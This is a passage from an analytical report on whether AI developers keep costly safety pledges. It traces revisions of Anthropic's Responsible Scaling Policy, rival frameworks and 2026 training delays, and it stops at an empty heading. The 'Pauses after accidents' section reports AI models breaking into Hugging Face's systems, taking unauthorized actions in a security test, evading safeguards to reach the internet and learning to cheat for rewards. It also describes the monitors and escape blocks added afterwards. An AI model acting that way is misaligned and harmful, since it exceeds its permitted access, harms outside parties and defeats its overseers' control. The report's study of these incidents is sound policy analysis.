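The scores for the White House commitments suggest that companies are less likely to keep a commitment when it is more burdensome. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also promotes their products, and all sixteen had joined a forum for sharing information. Five published safety evaluations, which can embarrass a company. Two shared non-public information with a government, and two red-teamed for every listed risk.

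The pattern has exceptions. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would have cost very little. Companies that make audio and image models scored well on marking their output, which takes real engineering work. Some of the low scores may reflect vaguely worded promises or secrecy. The researchers did not measure what each promise cost, so the scores cannot show how steeply compliance falls as cost rises.

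The audits also do not cover the costs that matter most to the plans. Publishing a framework takes some staff time and perhaps some legal risk, yet eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not done it ten months after the deadline. Delaying a valuable release costs far more, and among these cases the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex comes closest to testing whether a company would do it. None of the audits scores the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all, because that promise is tested only when a company concludes that its safeguards could not contain a model it wants to build.

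Counting broken promises may also understate how unwilling companies are to accept costly constraints, because they can avoid a breach by promising less. For example, a company that has promised only to consider a pause can continue development without breaking its promise. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined used discretionary language about pausing, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

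## Pledges to halt and how they were rewritten

Developers publish their promises to halt, so outsiders can follow how the wording changes. Anthropic has the longest record. It issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from any company, on 19 September 2023 and had published eight further versions by July 2026.

### The promise of 2023

The first version matched levels of capability to sets of precautions called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models at the time needed ASL-2. A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need ASL-3, which required stronger defences against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and promised to have the tests for each new level ready by the time it built models at the level below.

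Under the scheme, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted this commitment in an online argument that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

This was unilateral restraint, with one narrow exception. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" to help stop a reckless bad actor from causing a global catastrophe.

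### Adjustments near the thresholds

Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

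The same revision extended the deadline for a round of tests from three months to six. Anthropic had missed the earlier deadline by three days in one round, according to its history of the policy (2026). The company said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped the promise to prepare tests for the next level in advance. Anthropic said that capabilities do not develop in distinct levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It first activated ASL-3 in May, by which time the old promise would have required it to have the tests for ASL-4. Version 2.2, also from May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users getting round a model's safeguards than from a few employees stealing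 the model.

Each change has a plausible explanation, and a company learns most about a precaution when it is about to apply it. Still, all three changes eased a requirement around the time it became inconvenient. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company revised a requirement because it had learned something or because the requirement was inconvenient, since both lead to revisions at the same time.

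These revisions kept the central promise. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 (both 2025) open by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic also did what ASL-3 required. It says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers. This is fairly good evidence that a pledge to halt can change a developer's conduct, since its staff could not treat the safeguards as optional if a launch depended on them. Anthropic adds that it could meet ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but it doubted that it could do the same for the higher levels.

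### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

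Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped this threshold. The new one applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one, which had been Anthropic's working definition of the next threshold up. The change raised the capability required to cross the threshold, but it didn't save Anthropic much work in this instance, because the company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

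The larger change was to the promise to stop. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Most of the demanding requirements are now among the recommendations. For example, once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the developer's models. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports, but no promise to wait until the strong argument exists.

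Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's announcement of the new version (2026) adds two reasons. One is that the political climate had turned against regulation, so the company could no longer expect governments to impose the costlier safeguards on everyone by the time it needed them. The other is that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long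 laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Players in the climate experiments cooperated badly when they did not know where the danger began. Anthropic had a similar problem with thresholds it had set itself, since it could hardly ask rivals and governments to act when it could not tell whether its models had crossed them.

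In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It has met some of these goals, including one to build an in-house method of finding ways round its safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme together. Anthropic reported finishing this in October 2026, ahead of its target of 1 January 2027 (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). The company judged its own success, and chose its goals partly because it thought it could achieve them. This progress shows that a developer will do useful safety work without a binding promise, but none of the goals required Anthropic to hold back a model.

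### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to the policy still includes a limited promise to delay, which depends on what competitors are doing. Two of the appendix's three scenarios concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
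| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

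The first promise preserves most of the 2023 pledge, but it lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead, it can gain roughly three months for safety work, much as in Greenblatt's Plan C. The promise also depends on clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up. Anthropic may seldom have such evidence, since Amodei says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

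The second promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Suppose that two competitors are close behind Anthropic, only one of them careful. Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures, so it has not promised to delay. Yet this is the kind of race in which a halt would be most expensive, and in which many plans would need one.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival was careless. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. This matters a great deal when Anthropic cannot see what its rivals are doing, which it admits will often be the case, because the strict rule used to apply in that situation and now Anthropic is free to continue. Verification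 would therefore be more useful under the new policy, because good evidence about rivals could trigger a promise to delay.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 (2026), which took effect in April, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in circumstances that the appendix does not cover, though it was already free to do so. Version 3.2 let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

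Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the current one. It keeps all three scenarios but narrows the threshold on which two of them depend. Anthropic had earlier given an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency together improve ninefold in a normal year, so that doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold improvement. If progress were 81-fold but would have been only ninefold without AI's help, it could have crossed the threshold under version 3.1. It would not cross the threshold under version 3.4 if progress had been just as fast the year before, because Anthropic now looks for a rise in the overall pace. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The argument is reasonable, but the new definition also postpones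 the point at which Anthropic might be obliged to delay.

In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Even if this means a model has crossed the research threshold, Anthropic has promised to delay only if it also has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful.

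### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics say that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. When someone complained that it did not say clearly when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Some told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. That level of security is now a recommendation for the industry. A member of Anthropic's board defended the new policy with the same image, writing that it avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported.

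Drake Thomas, an employee who supports the change, provided the critics' strongest evidence. He wrote that the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the company now takes. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

People relied on the commitments as they understood them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, charged that Anthropic had used them to dismiss critics, recruit staff who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation, saying the company had hoped to show that if-then rules worked, so that legislators could adopt them.

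Hubinger's defence is that he said where the lines were but did not say they would never move. The policy's text supports him, since Anthropic always reserved the right to revise it. But a promise to pause that the company can withdraw before pausing gives outsiders very little to rely on, and few of them seem to have understood at the time that the promise could be withdrawn.

Hardly any of these critics think Anthropic should have kept the pledge merely because it had made it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz largely agreed, and also gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance rather than keeping the pledge on paper until it came due.

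Williams and Freund defend the revision on similar grounds. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, falling behind less careful developers. It could have kept the pledge and later used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer more transparency in exchange, which they think was the best choice. They note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and that they had never thought a pause likely.

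The old pledge may also have discouraged candour. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argues that a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if the admission would trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards. Describing the danger in a risk report has no such consequence, so the company can be more honest about it.

These are good reasons to doubt that a lone pledge would have held, but the collective action problem does not explain the whole change. Version 2.0 had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a reckless rival was about to overtake it. Version 3.0 removed the need to show that such a rival existed. Version 3.0 also leaves the temptation that worries Williams and Freund, because Anthropic may still justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from others. To do so, it must describe the competition in its risk report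 and get approval from the board and the trust, which is a real check, although it works inside the company.

For plans that rely on the willingness premise, the timing of the withdrawal matters more than who was right about the pledge's wording. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before any rival had made it too great a sacrifice to keep, because it expected that this would one day happen. Anthropic also paused general releases and delayed pretraining in November 2026, as Amodei announced, so it is still willing to stop in some circumstances. A planner can reasonably expect some restraint from the company, but cannot tell from its policy when that restraint will come or how long it will last.

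### What other developers say about rivals

OpenAI had made its own safeguards depend on what rivals did ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

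This clause is closer to Anthropic's version 2.0 than to its version 3.0, because the strict rule applies until a rival's release allows OpenAI to relax it. Outsiders can also check the trigger more easily, since a release is public and a competitor's internal precautions usually are not. But the conditions are weaker than they look. OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and being more careful than the least careful developer is a low standard. Once a dangerous model has been released, OpenAI could also argue that another adds little to the overall risk. If several companies adopted the same clause, a single reckless release could let all of them lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level.

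Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was more open-ended. In the February 2025 version, the company recommended some precautions for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether other organizations adopted them too. It did not say how many others would have to join, or what it would do if they refused. Google DeepMind thus separated company plans from industry recommendations before Anthropic did, and it drew far less criticism, probably because it had never made as firm a promise.

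In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but the thresholds were based on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor has already released a model that can do the same harm, Meta's model no longer enables it uniquely. The pledge therefore depends on what competitors release, which is easy to miss because the condition is part of a definition.

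All four companies have therefore left themselves a way to respond to careless competitors. This is sensible for each company, but it means that a plan cannot treat their pledges as independent, because one developer's refusal can weaken the others' promises.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

A promise can also fail without anyone rewriting it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. OpenAI was promising to commit resources rather than to halt, but the promise was still costly because the team would use chips that could otherwise have trained or run products.

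Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised fifth of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

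These accounts come largely from people who were unhappy with how OpenAI had treated the Superalignment team. OpenAI never published figures that would confirm or refute them, so outsiders could not check how much computing power the team was getting. OpenAI also set no schedule, so it could technically have kept its promise by providing most of the computing power in the fourth year. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its total supply then grew fivefold, the team would be entitled to only 4% of the new total.

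### Who can change a pledge

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who would lose out by keeping a pledge can also rewrite it. Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are proposed by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust. The board approved version 3.0 unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The trust can replace directors over time but can't veto a revision, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group advises, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees them.

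A notice period would be an easy improvement. If a weaker rule took effect only 90 days after publication, a company could not drop a threshold in the same month that a model approached it, and employees and critics would have time to object. Giving the trust a veto would put the decision with people who have no financial stake in the company. Developers could also let an outsider decide whether the conditions for relaxing a safeguard had been met. OpenAI's four conditions would restrain it much more if an outsider, rather than OpenAI, applied them.

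The California law that holds developers to their frameworks offers limited protection against rewritten pledges, because developers can change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance document, which leaves its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

A drawback of making pledges harder to change is that companies will be more careful about what they promise. Karnofsky objects that nobody yet knows enough to choose rigid commitments wisely, and Anthropic's trouble with its biological thresholds supports him. His objection is a good reason to let developers revise their tests and safeguards as they learn, but a weaker reason to let a developer decide alone, and without notice, that it no longer has to stop.

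## Delays and withheld models: what developers have given up

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models and stopped some training for weeks at a time, while their leaders called for the whole industry to slow down. The delays are better evidence of willingness to accept constraints than the calls, because the companies have already borne the cost. They are also better evidence than pledges, which a developer can rewrite before they fall due. The cost was sometimes very small, however, and investors bid up Anthropic's shares in response to its longest announced delay.

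### Offers to slow down

Anthropic made the most explicit offer in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Most of the piece describes how much of the company's work its models already do. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* reproduces the offer. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, would help build systems that let developers verify that rivals around the world had slowed down and that no bad actor was secretly using the lull to get ahead. Once those systems existed, Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause", so long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

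Anthropic was predicting what it would do, which is weaker than promising to do it. The prediction also depends on verification systems that do not exist yet and on what other developers near the frontier do, including Chinese ones. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the arrangement would be viable only if both the United States and China took part. Until then, the offer commits Anthropic only to some research on verification.

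The day before, OpenAI had argued instead that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules and safeguards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This position also postponed any sacrifice, in OpenAI's case until a government acted.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to slow down, or ask the government to make them. An executive could therefore sign the statement in good faith and still start a training run the next day. This may be why Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

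John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that the industry might need a way to coordinate. (A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.) Two developers that are both willing to hold back can still race if neither is sure the other will hold back. A public list of signatories including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, could help even though it commits nobody. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

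In September Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing, according to Karpf. On 30 November, later on the day that Amodei published his second, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and shared safety standards for more powerful models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) covers both essays and mentions no new delay at OpenAI. Approval of this kind requires a company to give up almost nothing, particularly if it expects any agreement to be years away.

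### What Anthropic kept when it withheld Mythos

Anthropic lost sales by keeping Claude Mythos Preview off the market in April, but it could still use the model, which was probably the best research assistant it had ever had. When Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of AI training code. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold.

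The restricted release did some good. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the programme that put Mythos Preview to work on defence, the model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. But withholding a model from customers does not slow work on the next one. It could even speed that work up, if chips that would have served customers go to research instead. Keeping Mythos from Anthropic's own researchers would have been more relevant to slowing the growth of capabilities.

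### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in the summer. During an internal OpenAI test, several of the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute.

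According to Nolan, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation even after finding evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, attributed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents to pursuing high scores, not to a longer-term scheme. Both companies traced the problem partly to their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards and may learn to cheat for them.

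These pauses look much like repairs. A developer whose models break into other companies' computers has reason to stop and fix them, whatever its rivals are doing. This fits formal models of races, in which a developer that is sufficiently afraid of its own AI will hold back even if its rivals don't. The summer's events are good evidence that a developer will stop some training for a few weeks after its models have visibly misbehaved, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger it had only predicted.

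Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that the employees' statement might have led to the pauses. This is doubtful, because each company paused after incidents involving its own models. Roon also hoped that the next pause would come before a loss of control. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called the changes of pace a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

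OpenAI and Anthropic did use the time to add safeguards. OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

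OpenAI slowed down again in September, when, Lotz reports, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model had evaded security safeguards to reach the internet. That month it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Shelving the model is closer to what plans for a pause require, since OpenAI gave up a planned product because of test results. But the loss was modest, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

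OpenAI's postponed stock market listing is harder to count as restraint. Altman linked it to safety, but the company was earning less than Anthropic and its target valuation had reportedly fallen, both ordinary reasons to wait. A private company can also train models as fast as a public one, as long as private investors keep funding it.

### Anthropic's measures of November

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. It also paused general releases of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei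 announced these measures on 30 November and said that no incident had prompted them.

The company had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to indefinite work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These reassignments partly address Adler's complaint that companies slow down without using the time. They may also be the hardest of the measures for outsiders to value, because outsiders don't know what those people would otherwise have built.

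### How much time the measures buy

Forecasters have estimated how long such measures would delay more dangerous AI. Each estimate below is for a particular milestone, and Lifland's estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
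| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
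| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A six-week delay gains less than three days because only the pretraining run stops. Anthropic's researchers, with the help of its existing models, keep finding better ways to train AI, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have found. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls the improvements that build up during the delay an algorithmic overhang. They allow Anthropic to make up much of the lost time once training resumes. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

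A waiting period works differently because it withholds the new model from the research itself. As Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, research continues with the best model the company was already using, which is only slightly behind the new one.

If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets the developer back seven days, because the work it does in that time would have taken seven days with the new model. If it trains five such models on the way to some milestone, it reaches the milestone 35 days late. If each model made research only 25% faster, the loss would be less than three days per model, or 14 days in all. The wait therefore matters most when each model contributes a great deal to the next, which is when recursive self-improvement would be most dangerous. Amodei compares the wait to "a control rod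 that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

As the example also shows, the estimates differ because Lifland's milestones come earlier than superintelligence, so fewer models, and fewer waits, precede them. With a 14-day wait, the delay grows from two weeks to four weeks to 37 days as the milestone gets more distant. The estimates are consistent, but they don't independently confirm each other, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI will accelerate. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both sets of figures are wrong.

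A longer wait also gives slightly less per day of waiting. A 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait but gives only 3.4 times as much (126 days compared with 37). This is probably because the longer wait slows progress so much that a two-month-old model is less out of date than it would otherwise have been.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, got a larger number, 84 days, by multiplying 14 days by six generations of Claude. This assumes that nothing useful happens during a wait, and he offered it as a generous estimate to show how little Anthropic was giving. Gould and Bostock's 37 days would have supported his argument better. Gould and Bostock also point out that even the 60-day version falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing could provide.

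These figures hold only if the developer keeps up the wait throughout, and Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment. They also leave out the effect of a rival that does not wait. If Anthropic would have reached a milestone 20 days before its closest competitor, and its waits set it back by 37 days, the world gains at most 20 days before someone reaches that milestone.

The rule also leaves Anthropic to judge which models advance the frontier and when their training ended, and it lets Anthropic use a new model during the wait for work other than capability research. Under annawang's proposal, the waiting period would have a clearer start, when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. It could keep training the model in the meantime, because blocking that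 too would create the overhang and tempt developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

### What the measures cost Anthropic

According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leads among US frontier companies are so short, and said those companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But if Lifland is right, the delay set back Anthropic's progress towards dangerous capabilities by only a few days, and so presumably reduced its research lead by only a few days. The company mainly gave up the chance to have its next model ready six weeks sooner.

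Nobody has published an estimate of Anthropic's commercial loss from having an older model for six weeks. Its obligations for computing power come to about $8 billion over that time, but it can still use the chips for customers and other research. Its revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If it lost a tenth of its sales over the six weeks, which is a guess, that would be around $0.8 billion. The pause on general releases could cost far more, because it has no fixed end and customers can switch to a competitor with a newer model.

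Anthropic was also progressing very quickly before it slowed down. A few weeks earlier, METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a developer that stopped work entirely for six weeks would still make 77% more progress in a year than it had made in the previous one.

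Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, which added about $260 billion to the company's value, given roughly 18 billion shares. The rise may have had other causes, and a single day's trading is poor evidence of what investors think about safety. Still, the rise counts against the idea that shareholders will punish any sign of restraint. Investors may have thought the measures were too mild to hurt profits, in which case they would react differently to a real halt.

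How much a measure costs the company is a poor guide to how much it benefits the public. Pausing general releases probably costs the most revenue but, as with Mythos, does not slow research. The 14-day wait costs little revenue but, if Anthropic keeps to it, gains more time than the six-week delay. To judge whether a developer will slow down, planners should therefore look at what research it stops, even if its lost sales are larger.

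### Sacrifice, signal or self-interest

Critics suspected Anthropic's motives long before November. Fortune (2026) noted that the June offer came from a company valued at almost $1 trillion that was preparing to go public. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" and "perfectly timed for the IPO", according to The Executive Brief. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and said in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what they would require of everyone else.

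The charge fits the offers better than the delays. A company in the lead gains from a rule that slows everyone equally, because the rule preserves its lead, and it can profit from proposing such a rule even if nobody adopts it. It does not gain in the same way from slowing down alone. The timing of the November measures also fits the charge poorly, since Anthropic announced them eleven days after its shares began trading, and announcing them beforehand would have done more to promote the shares. A cynic could answer that the company waited until it had the investors' money, and that it will need to raise more.

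Anthropic also faced pressure from critics. On the day of its market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. If the company acted partly to placate these critics, that motive was also self-interested, but it is one planners can use, because it would mean that public criticism can induce a developer to hold back a little.

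Amodei answers the general charge by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He concedes "a real tension" in his strategy, because a company in the lead has more power to raise others' standards but also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions. That seems a fair description of 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from sale and used it in research, and delayed one training run while it prepared for others.

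Even a small sacrifice could help if it persuaded rivals that Anthropic was willing to make larger ones. Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals something about whoever takes it, because someone with different intentions would lose too much by doing the same. A developer that never intended to slow down could probably have accepted the six-week delay, particularly if it foresaw the rise in its share price. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is a stronger signal, because a company intent on racing would want to keep them on that work. An indefinite pause on releases would be stronger still if it lasted long enough for the developer to lose customers.

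Häggström is less concerned with Anthropic's motives than with what it refuses to do. He notes that Amodei favours a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt one without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, unconditionally. Amodei rejects the premise, since he believes that AI can be built safely and that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first. They therefore disagree largely about how great the danger is, and a developer that shares Amodei's estimate will not act like one that shares Häggström's.

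### The case for a pause with a time limit

Häggström's position is called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in an essay that set off a long debate among people who worry about AI. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a stronger version, in which one company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities too. The company moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause.

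This limits what the company can lose. Irving adds that a company acting alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. He also disputes the common view that companies will accept conditional restraint more readily than unilateral restraint. To keep a conditional promise, managers have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals have paused, and he thinks companies tend not to act on such evidence.

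Irving has a point that conditional promises are hard to act on. Anthropic's June offer, for example, would be triggered by verification that does not yet exist. But his own plan ends with a similar step. The company that paused must decide whether its rivals' response justifies continuing the pause, and its managers will be under pressure to decide that it does not.

Anthropic's November measures resemble Irving's plan in some respects. The company acted alone, on terms it set itself, and redirected staff to safety work. But it did not stop its capabilities research, and its restart date depends on its own safety progress, not on what competitors do. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied in January. A rival therefore has no reason to think that slowing down would lengthen Anthropic's pause or that racing would end it.

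### Whether rivals followed

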